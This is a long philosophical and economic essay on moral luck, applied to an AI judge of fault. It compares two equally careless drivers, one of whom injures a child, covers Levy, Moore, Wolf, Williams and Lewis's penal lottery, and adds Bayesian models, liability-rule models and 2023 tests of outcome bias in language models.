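1. People deserve blame in proportion to the quality of their will, which means roughly the regard for others with which they acted.
2. A harmful act comes from a will as bad as the harm is severe.
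3. The person who caused the greater harm had no worse a will than the person who caused the lesser one.

Claims 1 and 3 imply that Ruth and Paul deserve equal blame, but claims 1 and 2 imply that Ruth deserves more. Levy suggests that claim 2 is built into the way people blame, even though nobody would assert it on reflection. On this account, blame evolved to protect cooperation by picking out people likely to cheat again. Deliberate cheating predicts further cheating much better than accidents do, so blame had to track what people intended. Others cannot see intentions, however, and cheats have good reason to pass off what they did as an accident. People therefore came to use the harm as an observable proxy for intent.

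On this account, people automatically infer a bad will from a bad result, regardless of what else they know, just as an optical illusion persists after one has measured the lines. Levy can thus explain the observations that Richards has trouble explaining, including that the intuition arises about one's own conduct and about imagined accidents.

The obvious rival explanation is hindsight bias, in which knowing the outcome changes how likely it seems to have been, but not how people see the agent's state of mind. Levy responds by citing a study by Lench and colleagues of people who believe that luck can make someone more blameworthy. The intentions these people attributed to the agent partly explained the link between that belief and the blame they assigned. This suggests that knowing the outcome also changes how people see the agent's mind.

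Levy concedes, however, that his hypothesis could be a special case of hindsight bias. If an accident looks highly predictable in hindsight, then overlooking the danger seems to require a worse will, so hindsight could be how results make people look bad. He leaves the question to further research. In the experiments by Kneer and Skoczeń, outcome effects persisted after participants had committed to an estimate of the odds. That result fits Levy's account reasonably well, but it doesn't rule out hindsight, since people may privately revise an estimate they have already given.

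Another objection is that if bad results make an agent's mind look worse, they should raise judgments of wrongness as well as blame, but Cushman found that they barely affect judgments of wrongness. Levy replies that blame comes from a separate mechanism, which develops earlier in childhood and is unaffected by reasoning about wrongness. As evidence he cites "blame blocking". When someone tries to cause a harm and an unrelated event then causes it instead, people blame that person less than if no harm had occurred, which is hard to explain as a considered view. Levy admits that neither this reply nor his answer on hindsight is decisive. The objection looks less serious if the leaf-pile study is right that judgments of wrongness and blame follow the same pattern.

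To dissolve the puzzle, Levy argues that we shouldn't rely on a proxy when we have better evidence. A doctor with a thermometer, for example, doesn't need to feel the patient's forehead. In the philosophers' cases, we already know that the two agents had the same state of mind, so considering the harm can only make our judgment less accurate. This is true whether the harm distorts our view of the agent's state of mind or our estimate of how likely the harm was.

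Levy also addresses how severely outcome-blind judges should blame the two agents. He would set the blame by the likely consequences of the act. Both agents deserve the heavy blame that people are tempted to reserve for the unlucky one if serious harm was likely, and the lighter blame if it was unlikely. If the chance of hitting someone really was 1 in 5,000, Ruth's blame should fall most of the way to what people would ordinarily assign to Paul. She still deserves some blame, because both drivers took a needless risk with other people's safety.

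The whole argument depends on claim 1. Levy considers only blame in the sense that a person's action by itself makes it appropriate to expose them to some burden, and he allows that his argument may not apply to other notions of blame. Someone who thinks that people deserve blame for what they do to others, as well as for the will behind it, can deny that harm is a proxy for anything, because they see the harm as part of what the person is blamed for.

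### Results as part of what people deserve

Michael Moore takes that position. He points out that people resent those who cause harm more than those who don't, feel guiltier when they have caused harm themselves, and feel when facing a decision that the consequences will affect the moral quality of their choice. He argues that the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. This argument was stronger before there were well-supported rival explanations. Hindsight bias and Levy's proxy would each lead people to resent Ruth more, whether or not she deserves it.

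Moore also tries to make the Control Principle less persuasive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that luck in ordinary speech means a departure from the normal course of events, not just a lack of control. A gunman who aims well and hits his target isn't lucky, even though he had no control over whether a freak wind would deflect the bullet. Moore agrees that luck in the sense of freakish events shouldn't affect morality, and thinks we confuse this sensible idea with the Control Principle.

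This works better for murder than for carelessness. Death is the normal result of a well-aimed shot, but hitting a child is far from the normal result of a four-second glance at a phone. If freak events should not affect blame, then Ruth's collision might not affect it either. Moore's defender could say that a child running out between parked cars is not a freak event, and that this is why drivers should watch the road. Whether the collision counts as a freak event then depends on whether one describes it by its type or by its odds.

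Moore and Hartman also challenge anyone who accepts other kinds of moral luck but rejects luck in results to justify the distinction. Zimmerman's view raises the same challenge from the opposite side, since he rejects nearly every kind. Hartman compares three women who each plan a murder. The first sneezes and cannot pull the trigger, the second fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and the third kills her target. Hartman thinks the first is less blameworthy than the second, although only luck separates them. He concludes by analogy that the second is less blameworthy than the third.

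The analogy fails if one thinks, as many people might, that the sneeze makes no difference either. Circumstances do seem to matter when they lead people to make different choices. A Nazi collaborator seems worse than a man with the same character whose employer happened to move him to Argentina in 1929, but Ruth and Paul made the same choice. Rivera-López offers a more general reason for treating results separately from circumstances. If we refused to accept luck in circumstances, we could hold hardly anyone responsible for anything, but we can easily hold Ruth and Paul responsible for looking at their phones without mentioning the child.

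Michael Otsuka defends a middle position that fits the driver cases better than Moore's does. He holds that people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided blame altogether, but once they have freely taken a bad risk, they may deserve more blame if it turns out badly. On his view, a careful driver who kills a dog deserves no blame, but a reckless driver who kills one deserves more than an equally reckless driver who gets home without incident, and the dog's owner may reasonably resent him more. Ruth could have kept her eyes on the road, so on this view she has no complaint if the injury counts against her. The argument is weakest where it moves from resentment to blame. The owner's resentment may be understandable without being justified, and the reckless driver may have gambled only with what he will have to answer for, not with how blameworthy he is.

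Anyone who thinks results affect blame must also say how much. Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence, overall culpability seems to correspond to the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, that would make Paul blameless, because his fault would be multiplied by zero harm, yet Nagel thinks the lucky driver has something to reproach himself for. One could add a baseline for the carelessness alone, but no principle seems to determine how large it should be, or whether a child's death should multiply it by 2 or by 50. Sverdlik has argued that it is not obvious how defenders of resultant luck could supply a theory that settles this. The problem is also practical for an AI judge of fault, because a system that counts results has to apply some weighting, even if no one has written it down.

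### What the unlucky driver should feel

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, thinks the claim of equal blame is true but incomplete. She imagines two truck drivers who both neglected their brakes, raising their risk of an accident by 10%. One kills a child, then has nightmares, cannot drive for weeks, and feels he must do something for the family. The other reads about the accident in the newspaper, gets his brakes fixed at once, and keeps driving without difficulty. Both reactions seem right. We would be appalled if the man who killed a child felt no worse than the other, and would suspect a psychological problem if the man who hurt nobody were tormented by guilt. But if equal blameworthiness requires equal self-blame, at least one of the men is not feeling as he should.

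She explains this by arguing that taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences is a virtue, though it has no name. Like generosity, it involves giving more than justice requires. Ruth should therefore be more willing than Paul to apologise and make amends, although she deserves no more blame than he does.

Moore objects that if we agree Ruth should blame herself more, we have no good reason to deny that she is more blameworthy. Wolf can answer with the comparison to generosity, since a person who gives more than she owes does not then owe more. But the comparison also suggests that "self-blame" is the wrong name for what Wolf has in mind. Domsky objects that people judge the unlucky driver to be more to blame, in addition to wanting him to blame himself more. Many people do judge this way, but that doesn't show he is more to blame, since hindsight or Levy's proxy may explain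 their judgments.

Wolf builds on Williams, who introduced the idea of *agent-regret*. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes the feeling as something like self-reproach in a person who is causally but not morally responsible for what happened. Unlike a sorrowful bystander, the driver wishes he had acted otherwise and may want to compensate the family. Williams observed that we feel sorry for the driver partly because we recognise his special relation to the death, which remains even though he was not at fault.

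Agent-regret supports the case for moral luck less than people often suppose. Williams's driver was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed, and nobody thinks he deserves blame. The example shows that people can have reason to respond to a harm they caused without being blameworthy for it. This view is closer to Zimmerman's conclusion than to Moore's. Nagel agreed that the faultless driver is not a case of bad moral luck.

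Williams's other example, loosely based on Gauguin, is a painter who leaves his family to pursue his art and whose feelings about that choice will depend on whether he succeeds. Nagel replied that if success could not justify Gauguin to other people, his feelings about it need not be moral ones. In a 1993 postscript, Williams separated morality, which he allowed might be immune to luck, from the wider question of how to live, which is not. He thought this made morality less important than philosophers had assumed. But on that later view, we have no reason to blame Ruth more just because results matter enormously to how her life goes.

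### Punishment as a lottery

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, David Lewis argues that it could be fair to let results affect punishment even if they add nothing to blame. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Dee hits and is put to death, while Dum misses and serves a short prison sentence. They are equally wicked, imposed equal risks, and are equally likely to do it again. The law also cannot deter successful attempts separately from failed ones, because nobody who attempts a murder makes a further choice about whether to succeed.

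Lewis first rejects the argument that success deserves harsher punishment because it is a sign of a more wholehearted attempt. He agrees that it is a sign, but an unreliable one. If older criminals were on average more wholehearted than younger ones, and age were a better guide to wholeheartedness than success, it would still be unjust to lengthen sentences in proportion to age. The same objection applies to an AI system that has learned from past cases that bad outcomes go with bad conduct, and that uses the outcome even when it has more direct evidence of the conduct.

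He then describes a *penal lottery*, in which the punishment is a risk. Someone who exposed a victim to an 80% risk of death draws a straw from a bundle of eight short and two long, and dies if the straw is short. Lewis changes this scheme in steps. An official draws the straw before the trial, and in a later version does so publicly. Criminals who win the draw get a short prison sentence, so that people still take their trials seriously. A reenactment of the crime, with a stand-in for the victim, replaces the straws. Finally, the original crime serves as its own reenactment, so the criminal loses if the victim dies and wins if the victim lives, as already happens under our current practice. If none of these steps makes any difference to justice, punishing murder more than attempted murder is exactly as fair as the open lottery with straws.

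The penal lottery can be defended as fair because everyone who is equally guilty faces the same odds, and we generally accept a lottery as equal treatment when a burden is hard to share out. One objection is that equally guilty people still suffer very different punishments. Pomona College's *Punishment lottery*, a set of class notes on Lewis, records this objection and a reply that people who buy an ordinary lottery ticket and lose can't complain of unfairness. Lewis similarly suggests that criminals volunteer for the penal lottery by committing crimes they know are punished this way.

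That reply is less persuasive for carelessness. Someone who buys a ticket wants to gamble, and a murderer knows that he is trying to kill, but Ruth probably didn't think of glancing at a phone as a risk. The penal lottery also assumes that the state convicts the winners and gives them some punishment, whereas nobody charges Paul.

A more general difficulty is that lotteries are fair chiefly for burdens that cannot be divided, or cannot be divided without significant loss, and prison terms and fines are easy to divide. Lewis himself compares the penal lottery with a system that gives every attempted murderer the same moderate sentence whether or not the victim dies. If such a system is available, a lottery needs some further advantage to justify it, such as lower cost or stronger deterrence, and Lewis treats its deterrent effect as an open empirical question. He doubts that current practice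 is just, writing, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

Even a fair penal lottery would justify only a difference in punishment, because losing it shows nothing about guilt. Lewis warns that people are likely to miss this, since the victim's death is both the harm done by the crime and the losing draw. An AI judge that relied on his argument could recommend a heavier penalty for Ruth, but it would make the mistake he describes if it explained the penalty by calling her more blameworthy.

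### Judging from the outside

Wolf notes that other people should respond to the unlucky driver differently from how he responds to himself. It is right for him to feel terrible, at least at first, and also right for his friends to tell him how small his fault was and how much luck mattered. To an impartial observer, she says, he again seems only as blameworthy as an equally careless driver who had better luck.

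An AI judge of fault is in the observer's position. Agent-regret is Ruth's to feel, and the grief and anger are for the child and his parents. The system can acknowledge all of these feelings in its findings. It can also record that Ruth's carelessness injured a child, that she has reason to want to make amends, and that she owes compensation, and still assign her the same degree of blame it would assign to Paul. In Zimmerman's terms, it would describe the scope of her responsibility accurately without raising the degree.

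Remorse could let the outcome influence an AI judge's assessment of fault without anyone noticing. If Wolf is right, a decent person in Ruth's position will reproach herself far more than a decent person in Paul's. A system that treated strong self-reproach as an admission of serious fault would then penalise Ruth for responding well, and one that treated Paul's composure as callousness would misjudge him too.

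There may be practical reasons to express blame unequally even to people who deserve it equally. Henning Jensen argues that because everyone takes some risks, blaming every careless person as harshly as those who cause harm would set a standard so demanding that people could hardly function as moral agents. He also argues that requiring those who do cause harm to accept punishment or pay compensation helps restore their integrity. The first argument is a good reason not to raise Paul's blame to Ruth's level. The second concerns what Ruth should do or undergo afterwards, so it is relevant to punishment and compensation but not to the finding on blame.

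### Which human verdict to align to

Designers who want an AI system to act on human values have to decide which human judgments express those values. Kneer and Machery found that people's immediate verdict on a single case of moral luck often differs from their verdict after comparing two cases, so a system cannot match both.

One reason to prefer the immediate verdict is that people keep returning to it. Nagel remarks that the judgments we have argued ourselves out of "reappear involuntarily as soon as the argument is over". It is strange for a public institution to enforce a standard that people can hold only while they are thinking about philosophy. Immediate verdicts are also evidence. Many philosophers test general principles against intuitions about cases and adjust each until they fit, a method known as *reflective equilibrium*. A designer who discards every intuition about single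 cases at the start accepts the Control Principle without testing it and without considering Moore's argument.

It is also unclear whose reflection should count. Seeing Ruth beside Paul encourages people to judge them equally, but a different comparison, such as Hartman's three would-be murderers, might lead some people to accept moral luck, so a designer who chooses the comparison partly determines the answer. Even when asked directly, most participants in the replication of the bypass study said that the outcome should count when evaluating a decision. Lewis mentions that reforming a familiar practice could cause unexpected problems or send unintended messages. He adds that such reasons may make it prudent to keep the practice but do nothing to show that it is just.

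One argument for the considered verdict is that the immediate one rests on errors and guesses. People who see only Ruth overestimate the odds, guess at carelessness that the story never mentions, or infer a bad will from a bad result. They would want to correct the first error if they knew of it, and a system with a full record of the driving would not need to guess at carelessness or infer a bad will from the result. Following the immediate verdict would then mean treating the limits of people's information as if they were values. Smith also observed that people acknowledge the rule even while their feelings go against it, so following the rule on their behalf is arguably more faithful to their values than following their feelings.

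Perhaps the most important consideration for an AI system is that its designers set a policy for thousands of drivers, some of whom injured someone and some of whom narrowly missed. Even if the system judges one case at a time, whoever decides how it should treat results is already comparing Ruth with Paul. Experimenters have to set up that comparison, but designers face it whenever they set the policy.

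On balance, the considered verdict is the better target for wrongness and negligence, where hardly anyone defends the immediate verdict after learning how it arises. It is probably the better target for blame too. It does not lead to equal treatment everywhere, because many people who have compared the two drivers still want to punish the unlucky one more. Some people who know the true odds and compare both drivers will also still think Ruth deserves more blame because she injured a child. Neither the hindsight argument nor Levy's shows that they are mistaken. An AI judge that blames Ruth and Paul equally overrules them, and its designers would have to defend that with the Control Principle itself, because no finding about bias can justify it.

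## Formal models of what an outcome proves and what punishing by results achieves

### When harm is evidence of carelessness

A tribunal that knows only that a driver hit someone has still learned something about how he was driving. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much. Suppose that 20% of drivers are careless and 80% are careful, and that careless drivers have an accident on 5 in 10,000 trips and careful drivers on 1 in 10,000. (These invented figures cover whole trips, so they differ from the 1 in 5,000 used earlier for a single glance.) If a million drivers make one trip each, the 200,000 careless drivers cause 100 accidents and the 800,000 careful drivers cause 80. Careless drivers account for 100 of the 180 accidents, so learning of an accident raises the probability that the driver was careless from 20% to about 56%.

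A safe arrival is almost no evidence of whether a driver was careful. Of the 999,820 drivers who arrive safely, 199,900 (19.99%) were careless. An accident is real evidence of carelessness, but weak proof. A tribunal that found every driver who caused harm negligent would be wrong in 44% of these cases.

The calculation is shorter in odds:

odds of carelessness after harm = odds before × (chance of harm if careless ÷ chance of harm if careful) = 1/4 × 5 = 5/4

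Statisticians call the ratio in brackets the *likelihood ratio*. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* (Krueger, 2020) uses an equivalent form of the rule, which multiplies the prior probability of a cause by the chance of the effect given that cause, then divides by the chance of the effect overall. An effect is weaker evidence for a common cause, because that cause already accounts for much of the effect's overall rate. If 95% of drivers were careless, an accident would raise the probability that a driver was careless only to 99%. The "good" drivers in Washington made nine errors in five minutes, which suggests that carelessness, if defined strictly enough, is so common that an accident barely helps to tell careless drivers from careful ones.

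Once the phone log has proved the four-second glance, the probability of carelessness is 100% for both Ruth and Paul, and neither her accident nor his safe arrival can change it. When the evidence is weaker, the outcome can change the probability. If a witness makes it 95% likely that a driver was careless, an accident raises that to 99%. If camera footage leaves only a 1% chance that the driver was careless, an accident raises it to about 5%, which is still far too low for a finding against him.

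How severe an accident was is a separate piece of evidence from whether one happened. Suppose accidents are five times as likely on careless trips as on careful ones, and a fifth of accidents cause permanent injury in either case. Permanent injury is then also five times as likely on careless trips, so the severity adds no evidence of carelessness beyond the accident itself. It adds evidence only if carelessness makes accidents worse as well as more frequent, as speeding does. A reviewer who infers more carelessness from a worse injury is assuming that this holds for that kind of accident, and should be able to say why.

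*Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) uses the term "backwards inference" for reasoning from a result to the mental state of the person who caused it. Bayes' rule shows when this inference is legitimate. The outcome may inform a finding of negligence only to the extent that the driver's conduct, or the risk the driver could have known about, is uncertain. It should then count only in proportion to how much more likely harm was under one version of the facts than under the other.

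### What the collision reveals about the street

An accident can also be evidence that a place is dangerous. Suppose children often cross on one street in nine, and a driver who takes a four-second glance there hits someone 10 times in 10,000. On other streets, the same glance leads to hitting someone once in 10,000. A driver who cannot tell which kind of street this is runs an average risk of 2 in 10,000, which is the 1 in 5,000 from the earlier example. After Ruth's collision, the probability that this is one of the dangerous streets rises from 11% to 56%, and the best estimate of the risk from a glance there triples to 6 in 10,000.

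A council deciding whether to put up a warning sign should use the new figure, and so should the next driver who hears about the accident. Updating the figure in this way is not hindsight bias. But Ruth could not have known the new figure, so a finding on her negligence must still use 2 in 10,000. Malle and colleagues, whose theory of blame Nobes and colleagues discuss, similarly hold that blame for an accident depends on whether the person should have and could have prevented the harm, and that "could have" includes being able to foresee it.

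Sometimes the collision is also evidence of what a driver could have known. If nobody recorded whether children were playing on the pavement, the fact that one ran out makes it more likely that some were in view. An AI judge may use the collision to help decide that question. If it concludes that children were in plain sight, it should base the finding on what Ruth could see, and it should say the same about Paul if he drove past them too. It should not base the finding on an unexplained rise in "the risk". When a system reports one probability of harm without saying whose information it reflects, this mistake is easy to make and hard to detect.

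### Fines for conduct and fines for harm

There may be reasons to penalise an outcome regardless of what it proves. Suppose one authority fines drivers £100 for every careless trip, and another fines them £200,000 when carelessness causes harm. Harm follows 5 in 10,000 careless trips, so the second fine also costs a careless driver an average of £100 a trip. Garoupa and Obidzinski find in *The Scope of Punishment* that, in a simple model, the two policies deter equally if offenders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average cost. But fining the conduct punishes more people. Among the million drivers above, it produces 200,000 fines, while fining harm produces 100, and each policy collects £20 million.

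The equality no longer holds when drivers cannot pay the full fine. Someone with only £20,000 can lose no more than that, so his average cost per careless trip falls from £100 to £10. It also matters whether careful drivers pay for the accidents they cause, as they do under *strict liability* but not under a *negligence rule*.

| Penalty | Saving per trip from driving carefully, if the driver can pay in full | Saving if he can pay only £20,000 |
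| --- | --- | --- |
| £100 for every careless trip | £100 | £100 |
| £200,000 for harm caused by carelessness | £100 | £10 |
| £200,000 for any harm, careless or not | £80 | £8 |

The strict-liability figures are lower because a careful trip still costs £20 on average, or £2 for the driver with £20,000. If using his phone is worth £9 to that driver, he drives carefully under the negligence rule but not under strict liability. If it is worth £50 to him, only the fine on conduct stops him from using it.

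Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proves a general version of this result. In his model, a person who spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing an accident with loss L. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. Under strict liability, people with few enough assets take no care, and above that point care rises gradually with wealth. Under negligence, people below a certain level of wealth, which is less than L, take the same care as they would under strict liability. People above it take the efficient level of care, because meeting the legal standard frees them from liability, whereas under strict liability more care only makes liability less likely.

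This ranking depends on what care consists of. Shavell treats it as effort, which fits an act like putting down a phone. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, as repairing brakes does, people take more of it under strict liability than under negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also allow for different kinds of precaution, and find a case in which negligence may leave society worse off, equally well off or better off. So there is no general proof that a fault-based rule is best when wrongdoers are poor. None of these results contradicts the simpler point that a penalty nobody can pay deters less than its face value suggests.

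People with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance, which limits its use as a remedy. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have borne. The law can make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that this tends to improve incentives if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken them if they cannot. A system that penalises harm may therefore still need somebody to watch conduct, in this case the insurer rather than the court.

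In 1979 the economist Bengt Hölmstrom studied how to pay an employee whose effort the employer cannot see. According to his *informativeness principle*, pay should depend on a signal only if it adds information about effort beyond what the other signals provide. Tying pay to anything else makes the employee's income less predictable without making him work harder. Applied to penalties, the principle gives the same result as the Bayesian rule. When the log is missing, Ruth's collision is informative and may affect her penalty. When a complete log exists for every driver, making the penalty depend on the collision adds risk but no useful incentive.

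Two features of driving limit this argument. First, the authorities often look at a driver's phone log only because there was an accident. No tribunal asks for Paul's log, so they do not have the same signals about both drivers. Second, drivers know things the authorities do not. A flat £100 fine is the same on an empty road as outside a school at closing time, but a fine for harm costs drivers more on average where the danger is greater, which gives them a reason to use what they know.

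### Punishment as a teaching signal

Drivers in Shavell's model weigh expected costs in advance, but many real drivers do not. *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) suggests that punishing by results can still work on such people because it teaches them. On this view, punishment evolved because it changed how others behaved, and even an accident is an opportunity to change behaviour. A project report by Cushman's group, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, gives the example of a child who breaks a plate while setting the table. A mild scolding might make the child more careful.

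Punishment teaches a person only if they could have acted differently, connect the penalty with what caused the harm, and then change the careless part of their behaviour. Punishers need not intend to teach. Martin and Cushman accept that people mostly punish from a desire for retribution, and propose that evolution shaped this desire because its effects were useful. They also suggest that automatic punishment is harder to exploit, since someone who punished only when it was likely to work would give up on a person who stubbornly refused to learn.

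If they are right, outcomes should matter more when people punish than when they decide whom to deal with in future, since intentions better predict what a person will do next. Martin and Cushman tested this with a dice game. One player, the Roller, divided $4 by rolling one of two dice. The "fair" die had a two-thirds chance of an even split and a one-third chance of giving the Roller everything, and the "selfish" die had the opposite odds. The other player, the Responder, knew the odds and stated a response to each combination of die and result. Some Responders could add or subtract up to $2 from the Roller's total, while others could stay with the Roller for another round or switch to someone new.

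Of the 31 Responders who could add or subtract money, 14 took account of which die the Roller had chosen, and 14 took account of the result. Of the 31 who could switch partners, 24 took account of the choice and 8 of the result. The contrast is less secure than it looks, because 12 of those who could add or subtract money treated every case alike, most of them giving the full $2. With these 12 included, the difference in how many Responders reacted to the result was statistically significant only after the researchers added the Rollers' hypothetical answers.

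Other studies have found a similar split. *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* reports that players based fines more on what others had actually contributed, and exclusion more on what they had meant to contribute. Martin, Leddy and colleagues (2022) found, as the title of *An Earlier Role for Intent in Children's Partner Choice Versus Punishment* indicates, that intent matters earlier in children's choice of partners than in their punishment of others.

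It is less clear that teaching explains the split. The dice game was anonymous, the Responders who could punish played only one round, and a Roller who picked the fair die had nothing to learn. Martin and Cushman say the impulse to punish misfires in such cases. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because punishment then counts as support even when there is nothing to teach. In a pilot where the same pair played twice, and a lesson might have been useful, Responders hardly punished or rewarded because they feared retaliation. Martin and Cushman also argue that a mere bias would affect every kind of judgment, whereas outcomes have a special effect on punishment. But Kneer and Machery found that outcomes also affected judgments of wrongness and blame, at least when people judged only one case.

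Martin and Cushman (2016), in *Why we forgive what can't be controlled*, tested whether people punish accidents less when the agent had no choice. In one story, a doctor treats a patient with hearing problems. One treatment offers a 66% chance of full recovery and the other 33%, but the doctor can publish a prestigious paper if the patient fails to recover. Some participants read that he chose the better treatment, and others that the patient's allergy forced him to use it. Across the stories, when the better option turned out badly, people punished an agent who had chosen it more than one who had been forced into it, although they thought the chooser had the better character. They also saw the chooser as more of a cause of the bad result.

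*The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), a Harvard dissertation, takes this kind of finding as support for the teaching account, which predicts less punishment where behaviour cannot change. The finding does fit the idea that people punish those who could have acted otherwise, but it is a perverse example of teaching because the doctor had already made the best choice. Punishment could only teach him to choose the worse treatment next time or to avoid treating such patients.

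The most direct test would be whether people learn better from penalties based on results. The grant proposal on Grantome planned such a test, using dice and darts, but the project report describes findings about how people punish and none about how well they learn. Not everyone accepts that judgments of responsibility began as a means of controlling partners, either. Gibson (2026) criticises two other evolutionary accounts for focusing on that function and neglecting how much the earliest such judgments depended on intentions.

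Even if the teaching theory succeeds, it might not require heavier penalties. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people interpret a punishment as a message, and expect a harmless punishment that communicates clearly to work as well as a harmful one. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (2019) found the same preference for communication among people doing the teaching. If punishment teaches mainly through its message, an AI judge could tell Ruth exactly what she did wrong and that it would have been just as wrong had the street been empty, and a longer sentence would teach her little more.

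Explaining why people punish accidents does not show that they should. In the Harvard Gazette article *What really matters* (2009), Cushman himself said it was worth asking "whether it might be fairer to focus on intent".

### Deterrence and honest records without the outcome

Suppose an AI judge ignores the collision and fines Ruth £100, which is the right penalty for a careless trip if every careless driver pays it. Nobody brings cases like Paul's, so only 5 in 10,000 careless trips reach the judge, and the average fine per careless trip falls from £100 to 5p. The verdicts are even-handed about luck, but they deter almost nobody. Correcting the penalty therefore works only if someone also looks for carelessness that did no harm.

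That requires monitoring, probably a lot of it. To keep the average cost at £100 without exceeding the £20,000 that the poorer driver can pay, the authorities have to catch at least one careless trip in 200. If they catch fewer, the poorer driver can't pay a large enough fine, which is also the problem with fining harm. Monitoring would also penalize some careful drivers by mistake. If cameras checked all million trips and wrongly flagged 1% of the careful ones, 8,000 careful drivers would be fined. Some people would reasonably prefer a system that punishes rarely but according to luck to one that watches every journey.

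Penalties for conduct also encourage people to improve whatever the judge can see. Shavell notes that an insurer can easily verify that a company has installed a safety device, but may be unable to tell how well a power company trains the operators of a nuclear plant. A company facing such an insurer will buy the device and may neglect the training. Written records are even easier to improve. After a two-minute conversation, a surgeon can note that she explained the risks in full, and a fleet manager can have drivers tick a box saying that they put their phones away. An AI judge that works mainly from documents is particularly easy to mislead in this way because it cannot visit the ward or the depot.

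The driving example shows how quickly doctoring reduces a record's value, and how much of that loss the outcome can make up for. Suppose every careful driver has a clean record, and careless drivers are equally likely to cause harm whether or not they doctor their records.

| Careless drivers who manage to produce a clean record | Probability of carelessness, given a clean record | Probability given a clean record and an accident |
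| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% | 53% |

A judge loses little by not hearing about an accident if few careless drivers can produce a clean record. But if most of them can, the record is nearly useless and the accident is better evidence, partly because an injured child is much harder to invent or conceal than a missing log entry. The case for withholding outcomes is strongest where someone else made the record at the time, by a method the person under review could not alter. Withholding outcomes everywhere gives people a new reason to falsify records and removes one way of checking whether they have.

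### Defensive choices and lucky escapes

Judging by results distorts behaviour in other ways, particularly when people can avoid blame by avoiding the decision. Suppose a bypass operation kills 8% of patients but lengthens patients' lives on average. If a physician pays £50,000 in penalties for each death on the operating table, and nothing when a patient he turned away has years of chest pain, each operation costs him £4,000 on average. That cost doesn't depend on how much the patient stands to gain, so a physician who responds to it will refuse some patients he ought to treat. The distortion comes from counting only the bad results that reviewers can trace to a decision. Giving full credit for lives prolonged would remove it, but those who judge fault mostly see cases that have gone wrong.

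Hindsight bias in negligence findings causes a subtler problem, because taking care no longer reliably protects people from liability. At the extreme, an AI judge finds every driver who hits someone negligent, and the negligence rule becomes strict liability. In the earlier example, the saving from driving carefully then falls from £100 to £80, or from £10 to £8 for the driver with £20,000. A milder bias reduces the saving by less. Shavell points out that if courts judge negligence unpredictably, people who dislike risk may also buy insurance against being found at fault, which they would not need if careful conduct reliably cleared them.

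Mirroring also teaches the wrong lesson to drivers who hurt nobody. At the odds given above, someone who uses a phone on 500 trips has a 78% chance of causing no harm. If penalties follow only harm, he may take his clean record as proof that he can safely use a phone while driving. *What people learn from punishment* proposes that observers use an authority's punishments to infer both how wrong an act was and what the authority wants. Observers who see a heavy sentence for Ruth and nothing for Paul could therefore also learn the wrong lesson, concluding that glancing at a phone is acceptable as long as one is lucky, or that Paul did nothing wrong.

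An AI judge can also give too much weight to a safe history. If each driver is either consistently careless or consistently careful, 500 trips without an accident should lower the probability of carelessness only from 20% to 17%. A system trained on past decisions, in which drivers with no accidents almost never appear as defendants, might treat a clean history as far stronger evidence than that. Safety bodies collect reports of near misses partly because waiting for harm is a slow way to find out who or what is dangerous. A judge that assigned blame only for harm would give people like Paul little reason to report near misses.

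## Tests of outcome effects in language models

An AI judge of fault can copy human outcome effects without anyone intending it. The language models behind such systems learn to predict text that people wrote, including many verdicts from people who already knew the outcome. Developers then adjust the models using people's ratings of their answers. Researchers test models for outcome effects with the same kinds of vignettes they give to people.

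### Four models from 2023

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023), Almeida, Nunes and colleagues gave Kneer and Skoczeń's vignettes to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemini Pro. All four models are now obsolete, so the results don't describe current ones, but they are still the most direct comparison of how models and people assign blame.

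In the separate evaluations, each model first estimated how likely a bad outcome was. The researchers then showed the model its own estimate, revealed either a bad or a neutral ending, and asked for six ratings: the probability of the bad outcome, how much reason the agent had to expect it, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. They ran each model 100 times and treated each run as one participant.

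The ending significantly affected all six ratings from GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. Almeida and colleagues measured its effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the spread of the individual ratings. The effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97 for these three models, compared with a maximum of 0.83 among Kneer and Skoczeń's human participants. For Gemini Pro, the ending had large effects on the two probability ratings (3.00 and 2.70) but none on the other four.

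In joint evaluation, each model saw both endings before giving any ratings. When people see both endings, most of the gaps between their ratings of the two cases are small, but the gaps in blame and punishment are not. GPT-4 showed this pattern more starkly. Its ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed detectably between the two cases, but its ratings of blame and punishment remained much higher after the bad ending. Claude 2.1 still rated the unlucky agent as more negligent, and the outcome's effect on its ratings of blame and punishment grew.

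| Claude 2.1's rating | Effect of the bad ending (d), one case at a time | Effect (d), both cases together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason to expect the harm | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Showing Llama 2 both cases increased every effect except the effect on its judgment of how much reason the agent had to expect the harm. Developers therefore cannot assume that showing a model the lucky and unlucky cases together will make its verdicts more even.

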